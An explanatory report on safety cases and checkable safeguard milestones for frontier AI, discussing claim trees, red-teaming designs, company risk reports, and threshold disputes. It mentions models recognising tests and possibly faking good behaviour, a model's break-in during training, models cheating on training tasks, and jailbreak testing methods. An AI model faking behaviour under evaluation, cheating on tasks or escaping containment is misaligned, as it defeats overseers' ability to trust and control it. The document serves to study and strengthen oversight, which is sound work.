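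The objective in the table is too strict to confirm by observation alone. By the rule of three, a system would have to run for about 30 million years (3/10⁻⁷) without such an event to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk is no higher than 10⁻⁷. Almost all of the support therefore has to come from indirect evidence, and the conclusion is only as strong as the argument connecting that evidence to it.

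### Arguments from inability and from safeguards

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards prevent it, that the system can be trusted not to cause it, or that credible AI advisers judge the system safe. For misuse, developers mostly need to choose between inability and safeguards.

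An inability argument is that the system couldn't do the harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work one out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with a threat model, such as a person without technical training using the AI to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They then choose practice tasks that require the same skills, and test the AI on them both alone and with human help. If the AI can't bring the novice up to the apprentice's level, the argument holds for that threat model. They look for the easiest harmful attacks, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

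An AI's failure on a set of tasks is evidence that it can't help with attacks only if the tasks represent real attacks. The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues states such assumptions as separate claims. It also lists "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to revise the case to handle those. That is a weak basis for releasing an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it.

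If an inability argument is sound, a jailbreak or a stolen copy of the model does not undermine it, since it does not rely on safeguards. But the argument stops holding as models improve. Once a model can pass the tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer has to argue from safeguards, which means showing that they work and will keep working.

### Eleven claims about one set of safeguards

The 2025 example safety case by Clymer and colleagues starts with an imaginary developer that has found its unprotected model would give people meaningful help with some large-scale harm. The developer's top-level claim is that, with safeguards, the AI assistant doesn't raise the risk of a class of harms above a threshold, *T*.

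Three claims support the top one. The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route, the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that route below *T*, and the safeguards stay in place. Clymer and colleagues break these down further, which leaves eleven claims at the bottom of the tree:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. No other route raises the risk above *T* | Experts' reading of capability tests |
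| 2. The developer corrects problems within a month | Its written procedures |
| 3. The test requests represent those of real attackers | Expert judgement alone |
| 4. The test doesn't make the safeguards look stronger than they are in use | A comparison of the two versions, with expert judgement |
| 5. Red-teamers are more able than novice attackers | Their skills, pay and resources |
| 6. The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Reasons why it would be unlikely to behave differently |
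| 7. The developer doesn't overestimate the delay from account bans | A separate red team, with expert judgement |
| 8. The uplift model doesn't understate the current risk | Expert judgement alone |
| 9. The forecast covers a sudden failure of the safeguards | Expert judgement alone |
| 10. The forecast risk is below *T* for the next month | The result of the calculation |
| 11. The safeguards stay in place | Procedures, and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove them |

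The case follows the five steps in the UK AISI's 2025 *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation*. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent, describes them, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are enough. AISI, which helped write the example case, contrasts this approach in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* with "a patchwork of disconnected evidence".

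For claim 5, the developer hires red-teamers with a record of getting past safeguards and pays them large sums when they succeed. The red-teamers own no shares in the company, because shares would give them a reason to fail. The developer also avoids training the system specifically against their attacks, because the system might then resist the red team better than it resists other attackers.

The claim compares one red-teamer with one novice, but after release many more people will look for jailbreaks, and one of them may publish what they find. The red team therefore keeps working after release and also searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks. The developer buys jailbreaks from black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to afford.

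The support for claim 4 depends on how often the developer repairs known weaknesses during the test. In deployment, the developer repairs them once every 24 hours. In the test, it also repairs them after every three requests that a red-teamer gets answered. Experts judge that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day, in which case the extra repairs make no difference. If a novice could use ten, the test would overstate how well the safeguards work.

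Claim 6 concerns evaluation awareness and similar problems. Clymer and colleagues give two main reasons why a model wouldn't fake good behaviour here. First, even a model with bad aims would be unlikely to want to help novices cause this particular harm. Second, language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. The second reason is now weaker, since Anthropic's newest models suspected a test in about half of the Siren scenarios. The first still gives some support to a safety case about misuse, but none to one about agents that break out of a sandbox for their own purposes.

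The month in claim 2 is a placeholder. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that needs one month to fix a problem has two months to notice it. The researchers leave much faster harms for future work.

### Which claim would do the most damage if it were false

The developer needs all eleven claims to be true. If any one is false, the safety case does not support its conclusion, even if the system is safe.

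Errors in some claims are easier to notice than errors in others. If the red team was too weak, users will find jailbreaks it missed, and the developer can react. But if the test requests don't represent what attackers ask (claim 3), everything that depends on them is wrong too, including the alarm meant to trigger a correction.

Suppose *T* is 400 units of expected harm a year and the developer estimates the risk at 300. But real attackers split their work into harmless-looking requests that the filters let through, and the true risk is 1,000. The red team keeps testing the original requests, so the estimate stays at 300 and nobody uses the month set aside for repairs. Claim 3 is therefore probably the most dangerous claim to get wrong, and only expert judgement supports it.

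The same is true of claims 8 and 9, and claims 1, 4 and 7 depend partly on expert judgement, so more than half of the tree relies on experts at least partly. The experts may be right, so this isn't a reason to dismiss the tree, but readers should know who the experts are and whether they disagreed.

A developer can also test some of these judgements. It could ask a second group of experts to write their own requests and see whether the result changes, or compare its test requests with requests from accounts it closed for misuse. Clymer and colleagues suggest using tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If people can't get a model to help with those, they probably can't get it to help with more obviously harmful ones.

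### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Reports attempt this kind of argument, although they cover several risks at once. The second, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and assigns a level of risk to each of several threat models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, reports that two of the four ratings went up from February, though none rose above "low". One of the two, the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, went from "very low" to "low".

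Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as "low", but was less sure of the rating because its best tests of this ability had saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. An inability argument can lose its supporting evidence in this way while the rating stays the same, so a reader who looks only at the ratings would miss the change.

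The report also disclosed a safeguard failure. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap may have done no harm, because contractors aren't the anonymous novices the filters are mainly meant to stop. But Anthropic took eleven months to notice it, far longer than the two months available in Clymer and colleagues' simulation.

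Claim 11 in their tree would not have revealed this. It is supported by the developer having procedures and by outsiders being unlikely to remove the safeguards, but here the developer itself had left them off. A daily check on whether the filters are running would be better evidence. For example, the developer could send, through every route to the model, a harmless message that the filters should always block. If an answer came back, the developer would know about the gap within a day.

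Anthropic did not have to reveal most of this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz considered the report moderately good news overall, provided that Anthropic hadn't left out the worst. Most readers can't check whether it did, though METR, an outside reviewer of part of the February report, saw passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

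A Risk Report looks back over several months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers write their safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. The Hugging Face break-in had shown that a model could do serious damage before its release. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

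The guidelines cover the model's training, containment and monitoring, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures. Under the guidelines, developers should find and fix tasks that models can cheat on, so that training doesn't reward cheating. They should track how often models recognise tests and set limits on that rate which, if exceeded, block further progress. They should also keep the graders used in training from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training is less likely to teach the model to disguise it, and store agents' actions in records that nobody can alter.

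The decision rules may matter more than the technical list. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes a process in which someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a "dissent report". The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

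| | Anthropic's Risk Report | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Covers February to mid-July 2026 | Applies before a training run starts or continues |
| Subject | Catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models | Reinforcement learning, not deployment |
| Main content | A level of risk for each threat model, with reasons | Measures and procedures that a safety case should cover |
| What is missing | A number that defines "low" | A level of risk that would be acceptable |

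By Buhl and colleagues' standard, OpenAI's guidelines describe parts of a safety case but not a complete one, because a company could follow every guideline without arguing that the remaining risk is small enough. Anthropic's report does include conclusions about risk, but it comes out after the models have been in use, too late to prevent any harm they have already caused.

Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that he didn't know whether the proposal would be enough, but that it would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has since introduced safety cases and now believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. OpenAI's leaders later proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of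 capability, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they didn't specify how this would be enforced.

### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system, and may look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents used merely to approve decisions already made. They also discuss Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in and thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning. He would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence.

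Defenders of safety cases can reply that a case should organise that evidence, and that a good process forces the people writing the case to face objections. Goemans and colleagues' defeaters and OpenAI's dissent report are both meant to do this. Their success depends on how often they stop a bad case.

Suppose that 20% of systems are unsafe, and that developers can write a convincing case for 95% of the safe systems and 80% of the unsafe ones. A convincing case then lowers the chance that a system is unsafe only from 20% to 17%. If critics find enough flaws that only 20% of unsafe systems still have a convincing case, while safe systems stay at 95%, the chance falls to 5%. A company that wants outsiders to trust its safety cases could therefore publish how many its reviewers have rejected and why.

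### Borrowed authority

Researchers often recommend safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues object that much of the work on AI uses the term without the methods. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not just because test aircraft didn't crash. Many AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. If AI developers don't use the methods that worked in aviation and nuclear power, success in those industries is no reason to trust the developers' conclusions.

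Bowen and colleagues, who studied tests with and without safeguards, took a British military standard to mean that developers could stop testing once they had one compelling safety case. Feakins and colleagues call this reading questionable because the armed forces keep reassessing equipment until they retire it.

The criticism is fair, but it weakens only part of the argument for safety cases. Buhl and colleagues also recommend them because writing out an argument helps people find its gaps, which would be useful even if no other industry used safety cases. Most practitioners in those industries believe that safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of this, so the precedent was never very strong support.

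Feakins and colleagues want to extend AI safety cases with a log of known hazards, including the action taken on each, and with evidence from before and during training, such as whether the developer removed material about weapons from the training data. OpenAI's proposal partly does this by covering training, but it leaves out deployment, so a developer would still have to connect it to something like Clymer and colleagues' tree.

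### Unquantified confidence

A reader can't tell from the word "low" how large Anthropic thinks a risk is, or how confident Anthropic is in that estimate. Two people could agree that a risk is low while one means a 1% chance and the other means one in a million.

Goemans and colleagues defend describing risk in verbal levels. They think nobody can yet reliably check a numerical limit on the risk from frontier AI, so a number would suggest more rigour than exists. Clymer and colleagues use cautious numbers, but they warn against too much caution because a test that keeps raising false alarms would burden companies for no benefit.

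British safety law can limit risk without relying on a single number. A company has to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means it can stop only when reducing them further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest applying this to AI. The approach works less well for the most extreme risks, since almost any cost could seem worthwhile to avoid a large enough catastrophe.

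Even without a number for the risk itself, a developer can state how confident it is in each claim. Suppose it is 95% sure of each of the eleven claims in the tree. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 57% (0.95¹¹). They probably aren't independent, because the same experts judged several of them. However they are related, the chance that all of them are true is between 45% (100% − 11 × 5%), if at most one can be false, and 95%, if they are either all true or all false.

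Developers can use the upper figure to work out how sure they need to be of each claim. To be at least 95% sure of the whole argument, a company can divide the remaining 5% of doubt among the eleven claims, giving more to those that are harder to support. It would then need to be about 99.5% sure of each claim, on average. Few people could honestly say they are that sure which requests future attackers will make. This exercise may lead a company to lower its stated confidence, or may show it which claim most needs better evidence.

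### What formal proof could add

Red-teamers can try only some of the possible attacks on a system, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including ones nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues mention two proposals for bringing more of this certainty to AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour using simpler systems to guard an AI, so that safety doesn't depend on understanding the AI itself. Suppose that an AI model chooses a patient's dose of insulin, *f(x)*, from readings *x*, and a small program gives whichever is lower, that dose or a limit *d*:

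dose given = min(f(x), d) ≤ d for every x

The proof is trivial, and it holds whatever the AI does. But it shows only that the dose never exceeds *d*. If the patient hasn't eaten, *d* may still be too much, and a dose of zero would satisfy the formula but harm the patient in another way. Someone with medical knowledge has to choose the limit, and the proof can't show whether it is the right one.

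"Guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, is more ambitious. It requires a mathematical model of the world that the AI affects, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee is only as reliable as the model. For example, a proof that treated every service in OpenAI's sandbox as secure would have missed the flaws behind the Hugging Face break-in.

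Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long questioned how practical they are even for simpler software. Better methods might change that, but "harm" would still be hard to specify. The insulin program can check a number before the pump acts, but whether a chatbot's answer does harm depends on facts about the reader that aren't in the text. A specification could ban certain words or topics, but a proof would then show only that the system follows the ban, and the ban might make the system refuse harmless requests.

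Formal proof is more promising for safeguards whose job can be defined entirely in terms of software. A developer might be able to prove that no answer reaches anyone, including contractors, until a filter has checked it. If the proof covered every route the developer actually uses to deliver answers, it could rule out a gap like the one that Anthropic took eleven months to find. The proof couldn't show that the filter recognises dangerous answers, so the developer would still have to test that.

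## How to specify a safety milestone that can be checked

A safety milestone is a safety claim fixed in advance, with a test and a threshold for judging whether a system has met it. If a developer turns part of its safety case into a milestone, readers no longer have to take an expert's word for that part.

Without a milestone, people have to decide what is safe enough when the system is already about to be released. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes this happening when Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public. Some people feared that attackers could bypass its safeguards, and government officials improvised by passing on their concerns informally. A technical report from the research organisation GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether such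 safeguards are effective.

### Thresholds, commitments and scores

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Much of what such policies contain only resembles a milestone.

A milestone for a town's flood protection would be a finished barrier that holds back 4 metres of water for a day and leaks less than a stated amount. A measured river level of 3.1 metres is a score, the town's rule that it needs a barrier if the river rises above 3 metres is a threshold, and the council's promise to build one is a commitment, but the town can have all three while its streets are flooded.

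A capability threshold is the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need protection. A commitment is a promise to act, often once a model crosses such a threshold. *Safety standards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example that combines the two: if an AI system can replicate autonomously, its developer must spend at least 5% of the training costs on security audits in the month before deployment. An outsider could check the spending, but a developer could spend the money and still have poor security, so a milestone has to specify the result.

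A benchmark score, such as a refusal rate of 98%, becomes part of a milestone only once someone has specified which system and requests it covers and what rate would be too low. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a standard risk management process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses any risks.

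### What to fix in advance

| Component | What to state | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| System | The version, settings, filters and products | The developer tests its app, but another route to the model has no filters |
| Harm and actor | Who might do what, with which skills and resources | A test with students reassures people about hostile states |
| Measure | What the testers count | They count refusals and miss harmful partial answers |
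| Threshold | The result that separates a pass from a fail | Somebody picks it after seeing the result |
| Test procedure | The testers, their time and tools, and the requests | The test stops before anyone finds a weakness |
| Limit on over-refusal | The share of legitimate requests that the system may decline | A useless system passes |
| Judge | Who grades the answers and who interprets the rules | The developer interprets its own promise |
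| Expiry date | When the result lapses, and which changes end it sooner | An old pass covers a new model |
| Failure | Which outcomes fail, including an unfinished test | A failed test becomes a "pilot study" |

Anthropic left the contractors' conversations unfiltered, which shows why the first row matters. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged messages. A milestone that covered only the public app could have been met the whole time. The GovAI report recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way a developer offers a model.

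The settings used in a test also affect its result. Timm and colleagues ran most models in FAR.AI's comparison at a high reasoning level, which lets a model think for longer before it answers and generally makes it harder to break. This is a cautious choice when the aim is to show that a safeguard is weak, but it can overstate the safeguard's strength if customers can choose a lower level.

People writing a safety milestone can easily forget to name who will judge whether it has been met until there is a dispute. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its own policy required for models with "high" cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when such risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue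 models may mean the company has* (2026). If the policy had named somebody outside the company to interpret it, that person could at least have given an answer.

An outsider also needs a record of the test. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It covers what developers test, how they test it and how the results affect their decisions. A developer could follow the standard perfectly and still report an alarming result, so it complements a milestone but can't replace one.

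### Rewriting a vague claim

The claim "The model has robust safeguards against biological misuse" specifies almost none of the nine components. The following steps turn it into a milestone, using invented numbers.

The checkable milestone defines "the model" as version 3.1 with the filters in use on 1 March 2027, through every route available to anyone outside the developer's safety team. It defines "biological misuse" as helping people with an undergraduate science degree, but no specialist training, to make or spread a known pathogen.

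A milestone that requires a system to be "robust" needs a way to measure robustness. It can count how many in a group of experienced red-teamers succeed when each works alone for 40 hours. Success means getting useful answers to at least half of 50 requests that the developer hasn't seen. Experienced red-teamers should do better than the people in the threat model, so the test should overestimate the risk from those people. A refusal rate is a poor measure of resistance to attackers, and the time to a first jailbreak depends heavily on one team's luck.

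The threshold follows from what the developer wants to claim, say that fewer than 5% of such red-teamers would succeed. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that 59 of them would all fail is:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

No successes among 59 would therefore support the claim with 95% confidence. But this rule is hard on good systems. One with a true rate of 1% would still fail about 45% of the time (1 − 0.99^59). With 93 red-teamers, the rule can allow one success, because a system with a true rate of 5% would pass with probability:

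0.95^93 + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92 ≈ 0.05

In the larger test, a system with a true rate of 1% would fail only about 24% of the time. The test takes 3,720 hours, which would cost about $400,000 at the top of the UK AISI's pay scale.

The limit on over-refusal could be 5% of 1,000 ordinary questions from biology students and researchers. That is demanding. Of the nine models compared earlier on *RefusalBench*, only Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused so few of its benign prompts. With a judge, an expiry date and a definition of failure, the milestone reads:

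> Version 3.1, with the filters in use on 1 March 2027, keeps people who have an undergraduate science degree but no specialist training from getting useful help to make or spread a known pathogen. This claim covers every route that anyone outside the safety team can use to reach the model. An outside institute hires 93 experienced red-teamers, who each work alone for 40 hours on 50 requests that the developer has not seen, using any of these routes. Biologists who do not know which system wrote an answer decide whether it is useful. The system passes if at most one red-teamer gets useful answers to 25 or more requests, and if it declines at most 50 of 1,000 ordinary biology questions. Any other outcome, including a test not finished by 1 May, is a failure. The institute publishes the result either way and settles disputes about these rules. A pass lapses after six months, or sooner if the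 developer changes the model or loosens the filters.

This draft still has a serious gap. If one red-teamer in 100 can find a reusable jailbreak, somebody will eventually find one and publish it, and a jailbreak that keeps working can undo most of a safeguard's benefit. The institute could therefore test the developer's monitoring as well as its filters by letting any successful red-teamer keep using the jailbreak without telling the developer. The system would pass only if the developer noticed and blocked the jailbreak within, say, three days.

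### Five hard cases

A model that refuses everything does perfectly against the 93 red-teamers but fails because it also refuses all 1,000 ordinary questions. Counting refusals would not catch a model that answers those questions too vaguely to be useful, so the biologists should also grade the answers for usefulness and count a useless one as a refusal.

A model too weak to be dangerous is harder to handle, because it gives no useful answers and so passes even without safeguards. The public is safe from that model, but the claim that its safeguards work is false, which matters as soon as the developer puts the same safeguards on a stronger model. To catch this, the institute can put the 50 requests to a version without safeguards. If that version gives useful answers to fewer than 25, the institute records "too weak to test" instead of "passed". SecureBio, which assesses models' biological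 risks, already asks developers for access to both a version as close as possible to the one they will release and a version without safety filters or safety training.

A system would also pass if the testers were weak. To guard against this, the same 93 people could attack a second system as a control, one that specialists have already broken in about 20 hours. If fewer than half of them break it, the test is void. FAR.AI's comparison had a similar control, since the attacks that failed on two models worked on two others. The control must be reasonably hard to break, because success against a system that anyone can break in ten minutes would not show what the testers can do in 40 hours.

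Hiding the requests makes it harder for developers to tune safeguards to the test, as long as the institute writes new requests each time. Developers could also retake the test until they pass. A system with a true success rate of 5% passes only 5% of the time, but a developer that made ten trivial changes and took the test after each would have a 40% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95^10). The institute should therefore register every test before it starts and publish every result, so readers can see whether a pass came on the first attempt or the tenth.

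No clause can fix the last case, in which harm moves to another model. If the attackers who give up on version 3.1 get the same help elsewhere, the developer meets its milestone without making anyone safer. The institute could measure part of this by giving unsuccessful red-teamers another 40 hours with any other public system, to see whether version 3.1 denies people something they can't easily get elsewhere (premise 4 in the argument from refusal to prevention). But it would be unreasonable to fail a developer because a competitor's model is unprotected. A milestone for the whole industry, such as "no publicly available model gives this help", would match the harm better, but no single company could be held to it.

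### Four real specifications

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, OpenAI's High and Critical levels, Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI each specify some of the nine components.

| Specification | What it is | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard 1.0 | A minimum standard for resisting known kinds of attack | Attack methods, requests, graders and a threshold | Over-refusal, adaptive attacks, accuracy of answers |
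| OpenAI's High and Critical | Capability thresholds | The kind of danger that calls for safeguards | How sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Capability thresholds | The actors and the scale of harm | Which tests and scores decide |
| EU code of practice | A way to comply with the AI Act | The steps of a risk assessment | A common threshold for every developer |

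FAR.AI's standard comes closest to a milestone. It requires "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" that keep known or easily found attacks of the listed kinds from reliably getting harmful help. People could disagree about what "reasonable" means, but the accompanying test is definite. An attack counts against a model if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests in one domain.

Timm and colleagues write that failing the standard guarantees that a system lacks state-of-the-art security, because other developers already use publicly described defences against these attacks, but that meeting it doesn't guarantee that a system is secure. Grading errors are unlikely to make a model fail, since the graders would have to be wrong about 54 requests to count an attack that never worked as successful. Outside experts partly disagreed about whether some of the requests on chemistry and explosives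 were clearly harmful, but a few poorly chosen requests couldn't take an attack past the threshold.

The standard works less well in hard cases. A model that refuses everything would meet it, and a weak model could fail it by giving detailed but wrong instructions, because nobody checks whether the answers are accurate. FAR.AI plans to assess capability more in later versions.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. Systems that reach High must have safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only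 a broad goal. These cybersecurity criteria are more specific than the general definitions, but two experts could still disagree about how many systems count as "many".

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached Critical. This is a sensible way to apply a vague threshold, because doubt leads to more protection. However, the thresholds don't clearly define how much protection is enough. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the policy isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify a level of assurance for the safeguards.

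Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is unusually precise about the people its thresholds refer to. CB-1 covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 covers new kinds of weapon with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19, made by a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace a specialist whom the team would have needed even with the best AI models of 2023, in a specialty with only hundreds of experts worldwide. The fixed 2023 baseline is useful because each new model would otherwise look harmless compared with the one before.

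Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in highly specific detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. But for CB-1 safeguards, it promises filters at least as robust as an earlier generation, its first Constitutional Classifiers. If Anthropic kept a working copy of the old filters, an outside institute could turn that promise into a milestone by attacking the old and new filters with the same methods.

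According to *AI Act Documents*, the EU code's Safety and Security chapter offers providers of the most advanced models a way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example policy based mainly on that chapter, has separate stages for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, with placeholder sections for a developer to fill in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar structure, with its own risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. A shared process makes it easier to compare how companies reason, but two companies can follow it and accept different amounts of risk.

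### Anthropic's two revisions in 2026

Anthropic (2026) changed the wording of two thresholds within two months. One was the threshold for automated AI research, which a model can cross by doubling the rate of AI progress. Readers had pointed out that the old text could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier because twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. If AI would normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the rate means two years' improvement in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

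On 26 May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The Next Web reports that the threshold had covered AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but concluded that they don't meet the new threshold. That conclusion would have been much harder to defend under the old wording.

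Anthropic's reason may still be good. If a shortage of specialists is what stops people from making new weapons, a threshold about replacing specialists is closer to the danger than one about "help", which a good search engine also gives. On thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will now overlook other routes to such a weapon. He also argues that a company should need much stronger grounds to loosen a rule when a decision under it is pending. One safeguard would be to assess the next few models under both wordings and publish both verdicts, so that outsiders could see whether the revision had changed any decision.

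Neither wording contains a number, so Mowshowitz complained on thezvi that nobody knew what score would have put Claude Mythos 5.2 over CB-2. Plans made with its help had scored at most 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic had not said whether a 4 or a 7 would count. Readers can't tell whether the result was close, and a later model could score 5 without contradicting anything Anthropic had promised.

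The threshold for AI research does have a number, which is a twofold increase in the rate of progress. Anthropic stated that its internal use of Mythos 5.2 had not produced that increase. Mowshowitz objected that one estimate put the speed-up at 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model gave 2 or more. The best estimate was below the threshold, but the true value could have been above it, and the policy didn't specify whether the best estimate or that possibility should decide the matter.

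According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledged the day after the release that it had met the threshold, in an update to its S-1, a document that companies file before selling shares to the American public. It based this on what it expected from future models, since the rule applies when Anthropic either observes or expects such a speed-up. The number didn't prevent a dispute, but it gave critics something definite to check Anthropic's statement against, which those who complained about CB-2 didn't have.

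### Fixed thresholds or expert judgement

A fixed threshold lets outsiders catch small failures as well as large ones. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. Nobody could have identified such a lapse under a rule to test "regularly". Fixed requirements can also make a company do work it might otherwise postpone. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it developed increasingly accurate filters to comply with its own earlier standard.

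Developers can train for a known test, and a fixed threshold may not fit later models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to rewrite its policy as models approached or reached its critical thresholds, most of which date to 2023. Anthropic responded to its late tests by extending the time limit to six months so that staff would not have to rush. That may have improved the tests, but it also shows that a company can easily change a rule it wrote itself.

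Experts can account for things nobody foresaw. Mowshowitz expects that Anthropic would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically had not. The same flexibility lets a company explain away a model that crosses a threshold at an inconvenient time, which he also expects to happen. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

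A developer can combine a fixed test with expert judgement if the experts can overturn passes but not failures. Suppose that the test passes 76% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. Independent experts then review every pass, and reject half of the unsafe systems and a tenth of the safe ones. This leaves 10% of unsafe systems and 68% of safe ones approved. If the experts could also waive failures, and did so for a quarter of the unsafe systems that had failed, 30% of unsafe systems would be approved (10% + 80% × 0.25), compared with 20% using the test alone.

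Expert judgement is easier to check if each expert writes down, before a test, the probability of a definite outcome, such as at least two of the 93 red-teamers succeeding. After several tests, anyone could see whether events the experts gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. Experts who are often wrong about red-teaming results deserve less trust on harder questions, though a good record would not show that they are right about catastrophes, which are too rare for forecasts about them to be scored this way.

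Expiry dates make it easier to replace an old threshold without changing one that a model is about to cross. With the six-month limit in the worked example, the institute could set a stricter threshold or write new requests for the next round, and the old rules would still apply to any test already under way.

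## Independent verification of developers' claims

The biology milestone in the worked example needs an outside institute to hire the red-teamers, interpret the rules and publish the result. For most safety claims, the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish.

### Why a developer's own results aren't enough

A developer can lose money and customers by delaying a model, so it has a reason to accept a doubtful result. It can also mislead readers without lying. Suppose a developer runs ten tests on an unsafe system, and each has a 30% chance of missing the problem. On average, three tests will miss it. A system card that reports only those three can be entirely accurate, but a reader who can't see the other seven results can't distinguish it from the card of a safe system.

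In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They don't think more disclosure would solve this, because only experts can interpret many of the relevant details, and companies have legitimate reasons to keep them confidential. For example, a full description of a filter could help attackers. They propose that independent auditors examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that everyone else can use, as accountants do with company finances.

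Other industries have had the same problem. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* describes a 2025 draft by experts advising the state, which discusses how tobacco and energy companies tried to undermine evidence of risk. The experts argued that third-party assessments could have given decision-makers better evidence.

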